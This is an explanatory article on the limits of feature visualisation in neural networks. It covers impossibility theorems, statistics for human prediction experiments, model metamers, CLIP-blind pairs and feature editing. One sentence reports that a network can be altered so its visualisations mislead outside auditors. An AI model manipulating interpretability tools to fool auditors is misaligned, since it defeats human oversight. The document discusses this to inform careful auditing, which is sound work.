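| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, although some of these assumptions still help a little. For example, the unavoidable error falls from half the range to a quarter for convex functions. Suppose a function of one input rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1. With a maximum rate of change of $L = 1$, it must be a straight line between those points, but $L = 2$ already allows both functions in the proof.

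### Two functions with the same visualisation

Even a weighted sum of two inputs can be ambiguous. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and consider

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. If $x_1$ is the amount of bird in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of branch, both visualisations show a bird on a branch, although $f$ responds mostly to birds and $g$ mostly to branches.

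(The paper's proof for weighted sums treats a minimum at (0, 0) as a case where the user can always recover the function. The example shows that this fails when the maximum is at (1, 1), but the answer in the table still holds.)

One natural reference near (1, 0) is enough to distinguish the two functions, as long as the user also knows the unit's activation on it. A photograph of a bird in flight at (0.95, 0.05) would produce an activation of 0.86 if the unit computes $f$ and 0.14 if it computes $g$. But a photograph with equal amounts of bird and branch would produce the same activation under both, because the functions differ by $0.8(x_1 - x_2)$.

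One reference is enough here only because the user has narrowed the choice to two functions. To identify an arbitrary weighted sum of $d$ inputs, the user would need $d - 1$ well-chosen references in addition to the two extremes, which is 154,586 for an input the size of CaffeNet's. For a neural network of unknown size, no finite number would be enough.

Limiting the search can also remove the ambiguity. If every input must have a length of 1, the kind of limit Erhan and colleagues used, the maximum of $f$ is at about (0.99, 0.11) and the maximum of $g$ is at about (0.11, 0.99). One visualisation then shows mostly bird and the other mostly branch. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints could make weighted sums predictable, though this doesn't extend to networks in general.

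### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

These are worst-case results. A decoder fails if it is wrong about a single image, and that image could be noise that nobody would show the network. The theorems also let $f'$ be any function of the right kind, whether or not training is likely to produce it. Users, however, mostly care about natural images and trained networks.

Geirhos and colleagues compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. One of these shows that, averaged over every possible way of sorting inputs into two categories, all learning methods are 50% accurate on unseen examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that learning still works in practice because real data have patterns, whereas nearly all of those sortings are random. The paper measures how patterned data are by the length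 of the shortest program that can output them. At most one in about 500,000 random strings of bits has a program more than 19 bits shorter than the string, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues could compress the labels of real datasets substantially. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, and even language models with random weights preferred simple sequences of numbers.

This reply is less effective against Geirhos and colleagues, because their counterexamples are also simple. A preference for simplicity gives no reason to expect the bird function over the branch function, since the two are equally simple. Knowing how the network was trained might help, because a bird detector is more useful for classifying birds than a branch detector. Geirhos and colleagues do not settle how often training produces units that behave like their counterexamples.

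People in the prediction experiments did better than chance with synthetic images. The theorems allow this, because a person's guesses may happen to suit the units in the experiment. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the same person would then do badly on other functions with the same visualisations. If any function is allowed, we can construct one that keeps the two extremes of $f$ and flips every other activation about the midpoint. A person who was right about $f$ will then be wrong about the new function. But that function would be very strange, with a high activation for one picture of a bird and low activations for almost identical pictures. The human results suggest that such units are uncommon, at least among those tested.

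Experiments on trained networks have matched a similar theorem about feature attribution, another kind of explanation, which gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to a prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a broad class of these methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at telling how small changes to an input affect the output. They then trained ten networks on each of several datasets, and both methods performed close to random guessing. On images, so did the simpler methods they tried, though each "part" was a single pixel, and few users need to know the effect of one pixel. The experiment shows that a worst-case theorem can describe what happens in ordinary networks, but it doesn't show how often feature visualisations mislead.

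The theory also implies that more linear units are easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured human accuracy. For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from photographs and recorded how sharply each search changed direction. People were more accurate on units whose searches began in a straighter line (the correlation between angle and accuracy was −0.36, with $p = 0.001$). The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness did not correlate with accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

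A visualisation of a unit's extremes is not enough to justify a prediction about its other responses, so that prediction needs other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods, including natural images. For example, if a visualisation contains a branch, that is a good reason to test the unit on photographs of bare branches. The activations for those photographs can then support or refute the idea that the unit responds to branches.

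Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisations, because someone can alter a network so that its visualisations no longer reflect its behaviour on natural images.

### What natural references add

Recording a unit's activation on a natural reference image directly measures how the unit responds to a real input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach for attribution. Once the user has a definite question about a network, running the network many times on relevant inputs can answer it better than a more elaborate method.

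Reference images provide evidence only about images of the same kind. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 photographs at random from a dataset and a visualisation leads to the right prediction for all of them. The failure rate for that dataset is then probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The result does not show how often the visualisation would fail on other kinds of image, such as photographs altered to fool the network.

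Top images have the same weakness as visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest maxima and behave differently near them.

A visualisation can also pass a test against natural images and still mislead about what a unit responds to. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualisation showing a realistic cow on grass would still pass the path similarity check. Testing the unit on photographs of empty grass fields would show that it responds without a cow present.

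### How much a score can vary by chance

Suppose participants answer 92 of 100 trials correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here is $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 100}$, or 2.7 points, so the interval is about 87% to 97%.

This is slightly too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that with 100 trials, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval:

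$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed score, $n$ the number of trials, and $z = 1.96$. For 92 out of 100, the interval is 85.0% to 95.9%. The choice of formula matters more when scores are near 100%. If participants get 20 out of 20, the usual interval has zero width, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%.

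All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials on the same unit aren't. They involve the same visualisation and the same unit, so a person who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will probably get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for grouped questions like these. In slightly simplified form, it is

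$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the answer to trial $i$ on unit $c$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $\bar s$ is the overall score.

Suppose each of ten units gets ten of the 100 trials. If two units score 10 out of 10 and the other eight score 9, the total is 92 and the clustered standard error is 1.3 points. If nine units score 10 and one scores 2, the total is still 92, but the standard error is 7.6 points. In the second case, people consistently misread one of the ten units, which the average doesn't show. In real data from a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one.

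When planning an experiment, the evaluator can estimate the loss of information from the design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of trials per unit and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials on the same unit. With ten trials per unit and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 2.8, so 100 trials give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The Wilson interval for 92% then widens to 79–97%.

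Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. Ten units are therefore too few, however many trials each has. The evaluator should also account for grouping by participant, because each person usually judges several units.

Testing two visualisation methods on the same units is a more efficient way to compare them. Suppose one scores 92% and the other 88%, each on 100 trials. Ignoring clustering, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points if the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, but 3.0 if their correlation is 0.5. Even then, a 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

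### Tracing the cause of a mismatch

A disagreement between a visualisation and its references can come from the optimiser, the image prior, the reference set or the network. To find the cause, the evaluator can change one of these at a time and keep the rest fixed.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for a related kind of test. They studied sparse autoencoder features in language models, using one model to describe each feature and another to score the description. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording, and compared the effects with that of changing the type of autoencoder. For one of the scores on a small model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the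 four measures, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. An evaluator should therefore check whether individual units keep their scores, not only whether the average does.

Suppose that a unit's visualisation shows a branch, while its top photographs show birds in flight. The evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. **Measure the random variation.** Repeat the search with new starting noise but the same references. Then keep the synthetic images and draw new references by the same rule. A later change matters only if its effect is clearly larger than this variation.

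2. **Test the optimiser.** Keep the objective and the prior, and vary the step size, the number of updates and the starting image. The theorems assume the true maximum, but a search tends to settle in the nearest interpretable one, as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* notes. A quick check is to calculate the full objective, including any penalty, for the top photographs. If a bird photograph scores higher than the synthetic branch, the search has failed to find the maximum.

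3. **Test the image prior.** Keep the unit and the references, and change the strength of the penalty or replace the generator. If the branch appears with only one prior, that prior is the likely source. A new prior can also make the search harder, so the check in step 2 is worth repeating.

4. **Test the reference set.** Keep the synthetic images, and change the dataset, the activation level or the rule for ranking photographs. If photographs from another collection show branches, the first collection was probably missing them. A different result in a very different collection may be genuine, because a unit can respond to different things in X-rays and in holiday photographs. Two similar collections should agree, although in the study by van der Ben and colleagues even two general collections of web text often didn't.

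5. **Test the network.** First run the same method on a unit with a known answer. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum, so among patches of a fixed length, the one that activates it most has the same pattern as its weights. If the method recovers that pattern and the earlier steps made no difference, the mismatch probably comes from the unit itself. The evaluator can then add branches to photographs, or remove them, and measure the change in activation. If real branches raise it, the visualisation has revealed something that the top photographs missed. If they don't, the unit responds to something in the synthetic branch that real branches lack.

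Geirhos and colleagues used a version of step 4 to test whether visualisations had low path similarity simply because they are unlike the images the network was trained on. As new baselines, they used photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. In nearly all layers, photographs of the same category in those datasets still had much higher path similarity to each other than visualisations had to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result. But they compared the new photographs only with one another, not with ImageNet photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how similarly the network processes familiar and unfamiliar photographs.

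Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that act together. A weak penalty might be harmless in a short search but let noise build up in a long one. If no single change removes the mismatch, the evaluator should try changing two at once, starting with the optimiser and the prior.

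## Using matched images to find invariances and faults in a model

An evaluator who has ruled out the optimiser, the prior and the references as the source of a mismatch can learn something about the network from it. If two images look different to a person but produce nearly the same activations, the network may be ignoring whatever differs between them. Researchers can synthesise one image of such a pair or look for both among real photographs. Images can also show that a neuron responds to the wrong thing, or to the absence of something.

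### Making and checking a model metamer

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Model metamers are different stimuli that a network responds to in the same way. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used model metamers to test whether networks are insensitive to the same differences as people. If so, people should still recognise what a model metamer shows.

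To make one, the computer records the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ of a photograph at one stage of the network. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the image $x$ over 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert}$$

Feather and colleagues used inversion without an image prior, because a prior would make the images look more natural and hide the difference they wanted to measure.

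Because the network is feedforward, two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage. They can still differ at earlier stages, and usually do. A metamer from a late layer would therefore tend to fail the path similarity check in the early layers, which is acceptable here because the aim is to find differences that the late layer no longer distinguishes.

The search never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for using an image. It had to match the photograph's activations better than chance, judged against a million random pairs from the training data. About 1,000 of a million random ImageNet pairs would share a category, so this is a fairly demanding standard. The image had to meet it on three measures: two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

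$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) - \Phi(x) \rVert^2}$$

For comparison, the squared error of 10–20% that Mahendran and Vedaldi reached in their inversions corresponds to 7–10 decibels.

The network also had to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. Very few images passed the activation test but failed this one.

### Can people recognise the metamers?

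Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and truck, and made metamers of them from several stages of each network. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then picked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original.

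The researchers asked people to name the object rather than judge whether two images looked the same. A same-or-different test would have been too strict, because people can see many differences that a network trained only to name objects does not need to retain.

Twenty-two people tried to recognise metamers from five standard ImageNet networks, and 21 people did the same for five others trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people's accuracy fell as the metamers came from later stages, and it was close to chance for the final stages. The networks still recognised these images as well as the original photographs. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for two speech networks. People had to pick the word they heard from 793 options, and late-stage metamers sounded like noise to them.

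Networks trained without category labels had the same problem, so the labels did not cause it. Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not help. Imperfect optimisation wasn't responsible either, because small differences in how closely the activations matched did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

All the adversarially trained vision networks produced more recognisable metamers than the standard ones. Adversarial training finds small changes to each training image that would make the network misclassify it, then teaches the network to classify the changed images correctly. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But people still failed to recognise many late-stage metamers, and choosing between 16 categories is an easy test because a badly distorted image can still suggest the right one.

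Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the search also made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but not by as much as adversarial training did. The penalty can therefore hide part of the problem without changing the network.

Resistance to adversarial changes does not seem to make metamers recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with adversarial training and those without it. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

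Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes about equally well. One had extra filters to reduce aliasing, which turns fine patterns into false coarse ones when a layer keeps only some of its values. Its metamers were much more recognisable than the other version's, mainly at the intermediate stages.

They then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks usually recognised metamers from the stages where people did, and usually failed where people saw only noise. The correlation was strong across 219 stages of the vision networks. Many of a network's invariances are therefore specific to that network. Evaluators can also use other networks to screen metamers before recruiting participants.

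Feather and colleagues point out that passing the test proves little about a model. A network that copied its input would pass because its metamers would be perfectly recognisable, even though it could not recognise anything.

### Metamers that several models share

If much of what makes metamers unrecognisable is specific to one network, metamers that match the activations of several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted the image for ten steps to match one network's activations, then for ten steps to match the next network's, and so on, for 40,000 steps in total. They matched layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

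At the earliest of these layers, every group of networks produced recognisable images. At the latest layer, the result depended on the type of network. A group of four ordinary convolutional networks and a group of three adversarially trained ones both produced recognisable metamers. The adversarially trained group's images were clear and close to the original photographs. Four ordinary vision transformers produced images that were neither natural nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognition.

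Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with classifiers instead of people. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found makes this a reasonable substitute, although they found it for metamers made from one network at a time.

A recognisable ensemble metamer does not show that the individual networks are free of faults. Each network has its own set of images that match the photograph's activations, and the search looks for an image in the overlap between these sets. The overlap always contains the original photograph, and adding a network can shrink the overlap but not enlarge it. Images that match the photograph in only some of the networks still exist, but the search excludes them. An evaluator who wants to find a network's faults should therefore make metamers from that network alone. Ensemble metamers are better for finding what a group of networks has in common.

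In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) studied these common properties on a larger scale. They fitted models that predict brain responses from the activations of 80 image classifiers in 15 families, such as VGG and ConvNeXt. The brain data came from scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each target photograph and family, they then made one image for which all the family's models predicted nearly the same responses as for the photograph, which gave 9,000 metamers.

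Each metamer was scored by how much it changed the predictions of every family, where 0 means no change and 1 is the average squared difference between the predictions for two unrelated photographs. The average score was 0.087 for the family that a metamer was made for and 0.413 for other families. The low score for the metamer's own family is unsurprising, because the search was designed to achieve it. The higher score for other families shows that they responded to many of the changes that barely affected the first family, though on average much less than they would to a different photograph.

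The results also depended on which family the metamers were made for. Suppose family B is insensitive to everything that family A is insensitive to, and to colour as well. Metamers made for A would then work for B, but those made for B could have the wrong colours and fail for A. Ono and colleagues found that 90.7% of such imbalances, measured by squared size, came from general tendencies of each family rather than relationships between particular pairs. These metamers match predicted brain responses, so they do not show whether a person would recognise them.

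### A real invariance, or an input the model never meets?

An unrecognisable metamer shows that the network gives nearly the same activations to two very different inputs. This invariance is real, but it may have little to do with how the network handles photographs. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that many functions fit the same training data, so networks that give the same outputs for natural images can easily give different outputs on other inputs. They also note that some of these networks behave much like people in tests with natural images and sounds.

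They reply that adversarial training and anti-aliasing filters bring networks closer to people, so the mismatch isn't an inevitable result of learning from limited data. This is a good reason to regard the mismatch as a flaw in a model of human vision, but less convincing evidence that it affects how the network performs on photographs.

A calculation by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, helps to show which invariances exist close to real inputs. They studied networks that process graphs, meaning sets of points with links between them, but the calculation applies to any smooth function. If the input has $d$ values and a small change to it can affect the output in $r$ independent ways, then

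$$\text{dimension of the metamer set} = d - r$$

near that input. CaffeNet has 154,587 input values and 1,000 outputs, so $r$ is at most 1,000. At any typical photograph, there are then at least 153,587 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the outputs almost unchanged.

A photograph with a tiny change still looks natural, so these invariances apply to inputs the network receives. Most of them may be harmless, since many of these directions probably amount to faint noise that people ignore too. The count doesn't distinguish those from directions that would remove something important. It also doesn't cover images far from the photograph, where a search that starts from noise usually ends up.

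One way to judge whether a matched image matters is to consider who supplies the model's inputs. If strangers can upload any image, one that looks like noise but that the model classifies as a dog may matter even though no camera would produce it.

An evaluator can also turn the difference between a photograph and its metamer into an edit to apply to other photographs. If the metamers of a dog keep the fur but scatter the legs, the evaluator can rearrange parts of real dog photographs and check whether the activations stay about the same. The evaluator should compare any change in activations with the change caused by a harmless edit, such as a small shift. This method works only when the metamer is clear enough to suggest an edit, which rules out noise-like metamers. *MAME*, a method that explores metamers with the help of human feedback, is based on the related idea that inputs a system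 treats as equivalent must share something the system is sensitive to.

The third is to look for two real photographs that the network confuses.

### Photographs that a model treats as alike

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for such photographs to explain why AI assistants that accept images got simple visual questions wrong. Many of these assistants receive images through CLIP, whose image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. If two clearly different pictures have nearly the same embedding, CLIP has probably lost all or most of the difference between them.

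To find candidates automatically, the researchers used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, as a second measure of whether two images differ. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

They then inspected the pairs and wrote questions about differences CLIP seemed to miss, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing between two answers scores 25%. If questions were scored individually, a model that gave the same answer for both images would score 50% without detecting any difference between them.

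Most of the models tested in late 2023 scored below 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini did better, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The human score is for single questions, while the models were scored on pairs. If a person's two answers in a pair were independent, people would get both right in about 92% of pairs, so the gap remains very large.

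Current results are much better. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 87.7% on single questions and 77.3% on pairs, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The 2024 scores are therefore weak evidence of what AI assistants can see today. But the benchmark's pairs are specific to one version of CLIP, so a newer model could score highly and still have blind pairs of its own. To check, an evaluator would have to repeat the search with that model's encoder.

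Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. In a separate test with 15 image-text pairs per pattern, larger CLIP-type models and larger training sets helped with only two patterns: colour and appearance, and state and condition. The original CLIP averaged 19.3% over the nine patterns, and the best of the larger models averaged 39.3%.

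They also tested whether the encoder was responsible by giving the assistant LLaVA a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 activations. LLaVA scored 5.5% on MMVP with CLIP alone and 18.7% with one quarter CLIP and three quarters DINOv2, although it became worse at following instructions. Alternating between the two encoders' outputs raised the score from 5.5% to 16.7% without that loss. Increasing the image resolution instead had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from giving the assistant more image tokens.

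Other results from the same experiments suggest that CLIP had not lost all of this information. At the higher resolution, LLaVA scored 6.0%, while its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which also used CLIP, scored 24.7%. This improvement was larger than the one from adding DINOv2 to the original LLaVA. The search for blind pairs compares one overall embedding per image, but at this resolution the assistants receive 576 separate lists of numbers per image, which can differ even when the overall embeddings are similar. An evaluator should therefore attribute the invariance only to the embedding used in the search, and test whether it also holds for the activations that the rest of the system receives.

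The main objection to metamers doesn't apply to blind pairs, because both images are real. Nobody optimised either image against the network, so the similarity of their embeddings can't result from a search that exploits the network's response to unnatural inputs.

A photograph that closely matches a given target across a whole layer is hard to find, but such pairs are easier to find because there are far more comparisons to make. A collection of 1.3 million photographs has 1.3 million candidates for one target and about 845 billion possible pairs. If one pair in a billion were confusable, the collection would contain about 845 confusable pairs. Finding 150 of them proves that the fault exists but doesn't show how often it occurs. To estimate its frequency, an evaluator could draw photographs at random, change one property, such as the direction a dog faces, and measure how often the embedding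 hardly changes.

The method also depends on DINOv2. If both encoders are insensitive to the same difference, the search can't find it, so an evaluator should repeat the search with several reference encoders.

### From a visualisation to a fault

Blind pairs show what a model overlooks. A model can also rely on something it should ignore, and a visualisation may be the first sign of this. One way to look for such faults is used in *DiG-IN* (2024), where Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein steer a diffusion model towards images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. Their results supported the earlier finding that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on shape. They also found systematic errors in CLIP when it classifies images by comparing them with category names.

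Comparing two classifiers, rather than visualising one, makes it easier to tell whether a pattern comes only from the generator. The generator adds its own details to every image, but both searches use the same generator. If a pattern appears when the search favours the first classifier and disappears when it favours the second, the generator alone is unlikely to be the source.

The evaluator still needs real photographs to confirm the fault. Suppose the generated images suggest that a classifier mistakes cars in snow for snowploughs. The evaluator can collect 200 photographs of cars in snow and 200 of similar cars on dry roads. If the classifier gets 30% of the snow photographs wrong and 5% of the others, and a second classifier gets about 5% of both wrong, the visualisation has pointed to a real weakness in the first. If the first classifier's error rates on the two sets are similar, the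 fault may be limited to generated images.

Someone first has to recognise what a visualisation shows, which can be difficult even for specialists. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* with a vision transformer for tissue samples. They added a final layer to UNI, a model trained on pathology images, to sort small patches of tissue into categories. They then searched in Fourier space for images that maximised the raw score of each category.

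Four pathologists labelled real patches and visualisations from nine types of colorectal tissue. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between pathologists and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. It was 0.75 for the real patches and 0.31 for the visualisations. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, two of them would agree on about 78% of the real patches but only 39% of the visualisations.

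The visualisations were easiest to recognise for tissues that look distinctive, and much less distinct for similar cancers, such as those of the colon and the rectum. The pathologists also agreed less about the real patches when the categories were cancer subtypes, so the network isn't necessarily at fault. Without the real images as a baseline, the evaluator might have blamed the network or the visualisation method for an ambiguity in the tissue.

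Gustav and colleagues also made activation atlases. They arranged the activations of many patches on a map so that similar ones were close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and inverted each average to produce an image. Agreement on these images was 0.58 for tissue types, 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.11 for cancer subtypes. The atlases separated the categories best where pathologists agreed about real images.

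The researchers treat agreement among pathologists as a sign that the images show something recognisable, not as proof that the network works correctly. Four pathologists could all recognise a tumour in a visualisation even if the network relied partly on the colour of the stain. An evaluator could check for this by changing the stain colour in real patches and seeing whether the category scores change. When pathologists can't agree on what a visualisation shows, they are unlikely to notice that it shows the wrong thing.

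### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some faults don't show up in either visualisations or top photographs, because the concept that affects the neuron's activation is missing from both. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. For instance, a neuron for Irish setters may respond both to features of that breed and to the absence of other breeds' snouts.

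A network can produce this behaviour with a single negative weight. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU step is

$$z = 2s - 3p$$

where $s$ is 1 if the image contains features of a setter and $p$ is 1 if it contains the snout of a spaniel. A photograph of a setter gives 2, one with neither gives 0, one with both gives −1, and one of a spaniel alone gives −3. Maximising the activation gives a picture of a setter without a spaniel, and the top photographs show the same. Both suggest a simple setter detector, so someone who relied on them would wrongly expect a strong response to a photograph of the two dogs together.

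As a remedy, Hesse and colleagues propose also searching for the image that minimises $z$. *Feature Visualization* had already used minimisation, but had not linked it to the absence of concepts. Minimisation requires the value before the ReLU step, as does ranking photographs by their lowest activations.

Hesse and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small hand-built network that detects motion, modelled on a circuit in the fruit fly. One of its outputs subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The images that activated this output most did not reveal the subtraction, but minimising the output showed that right-to-left motion inhibits it. The paper also reports that networks trained on ImageNet use the absence of concepts, especially to distinguish similar categories, and that removing a bias from a network works better when researchers take these absences into account.

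Natural references can help here too, if they include photographs with the lowest activations. But a spaniel in a low-activation photograph doesn't prove inhibition, because the activation might be low only because there is no setter. An activation of −3 rather than 0 is a useful clue, but editing a photograph is a better test. If adding a spaniel to a photograph of a setter lowers the activation from 2 to −1, the spaniel inhibits the neuron.

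Leaving low-activation reference images out of a prediction experiment stops participants from answering by elimination, but it also removes the only images that could reveal a concept that inhibits the neuron. For neurons inhibited by a concept, it is better to keep these images and measure the effect of elimination with a control group.

### Editing a feature and reconstructing the image

High- and low-activation photographs can still leave several explanations for what a feature responds to. A feature that is active for birds with pale tails may respond to the tail's colour, the tail's position or the bird being in flight. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate such possibilities by changing the feature inside the network and turning the result back into an image.

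They use sparse autoencoder features from two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Let $h$ be the network's activations for one patch of a photograph, $z_k$ the activation of feature $k$ and $w_k$ the direction that represents it. The edited activations are

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The method adds only this change to the original activations, because rebuilding all of them with the sparse autoencoder would introduce errors in other features. It also limits the edit to the patches where the feature is most active. A trained decoder then converts the edited activations into an image.

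In the pale-tail example, strengthening the feature made the tail brighter and whiter in the reconstruction. This suggests that the feature represents white tail feathers rather than a pose or flight.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such images improve prediction, using 1,000 features and five pairs of held-out photographs for each. The two photographs in a pair had similar activations overall but very different activations for that feature. The AI model GPT-5.6-Terra had to say which photograph activated the feature more. This is harder than comparing a unit's most and least activating photographs, which often show completely different scenes. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy, in per cent, with different kinds of evidence. "High" and "low" stand for photographs with high and low activations, and "edited" for the reconstructions. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds.

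| Dataset and network | Text description | High | High and edited | High and low | High, low and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
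| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Using all three kinds of image gave the best accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but the low-activation photographs helped much more than the reconstructions. Adding low-activation photographs to the high-activation ones raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 points, and then adding the reconstructions raised it by another 1.0. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, the reconstructions lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with low-activation photographs and by 3.3 points without them.

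A one-point gain could be partly due to chance. If each setting used 5,000 pairs, the standard error of each score would be about 0.6 points, even before allowing for the five pairs that share a feature. The consistency across settings is stronger evidence than any single gain, although the settings are not independent because they share a predictor and some photographs.

Giving a control group reconstructions in which a different feature had changed would also test whether the predictor used the content of the edit. If accuracy rose just as much in that group, the benefit would come from having additional pictures. Because the predictor was an AI model, the experiment doesn't show how much the reconstructions would help people.

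Gu and colleagues found that editing changed a patch feature's activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. An evaluator should therefore feed each reconstruction back into the network and discard those in which the feature didn't change as intended.

Results were better for features of the whole image, which the network represents in a separate summary called the CLS token. The decoder can't turn this summary into an image, so the method finds the patch features that influence it most and edits them at the same time. The summary feature then changed in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

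Even a successful edit can change more than the chosen feature, and the decoder may add typical details of its own, so the feature may not respond to the white tail itself. An evaluator could test this with real photographs of birds of the same species in similar poses, checking whether the feature is more active for white tails than for darker ones.
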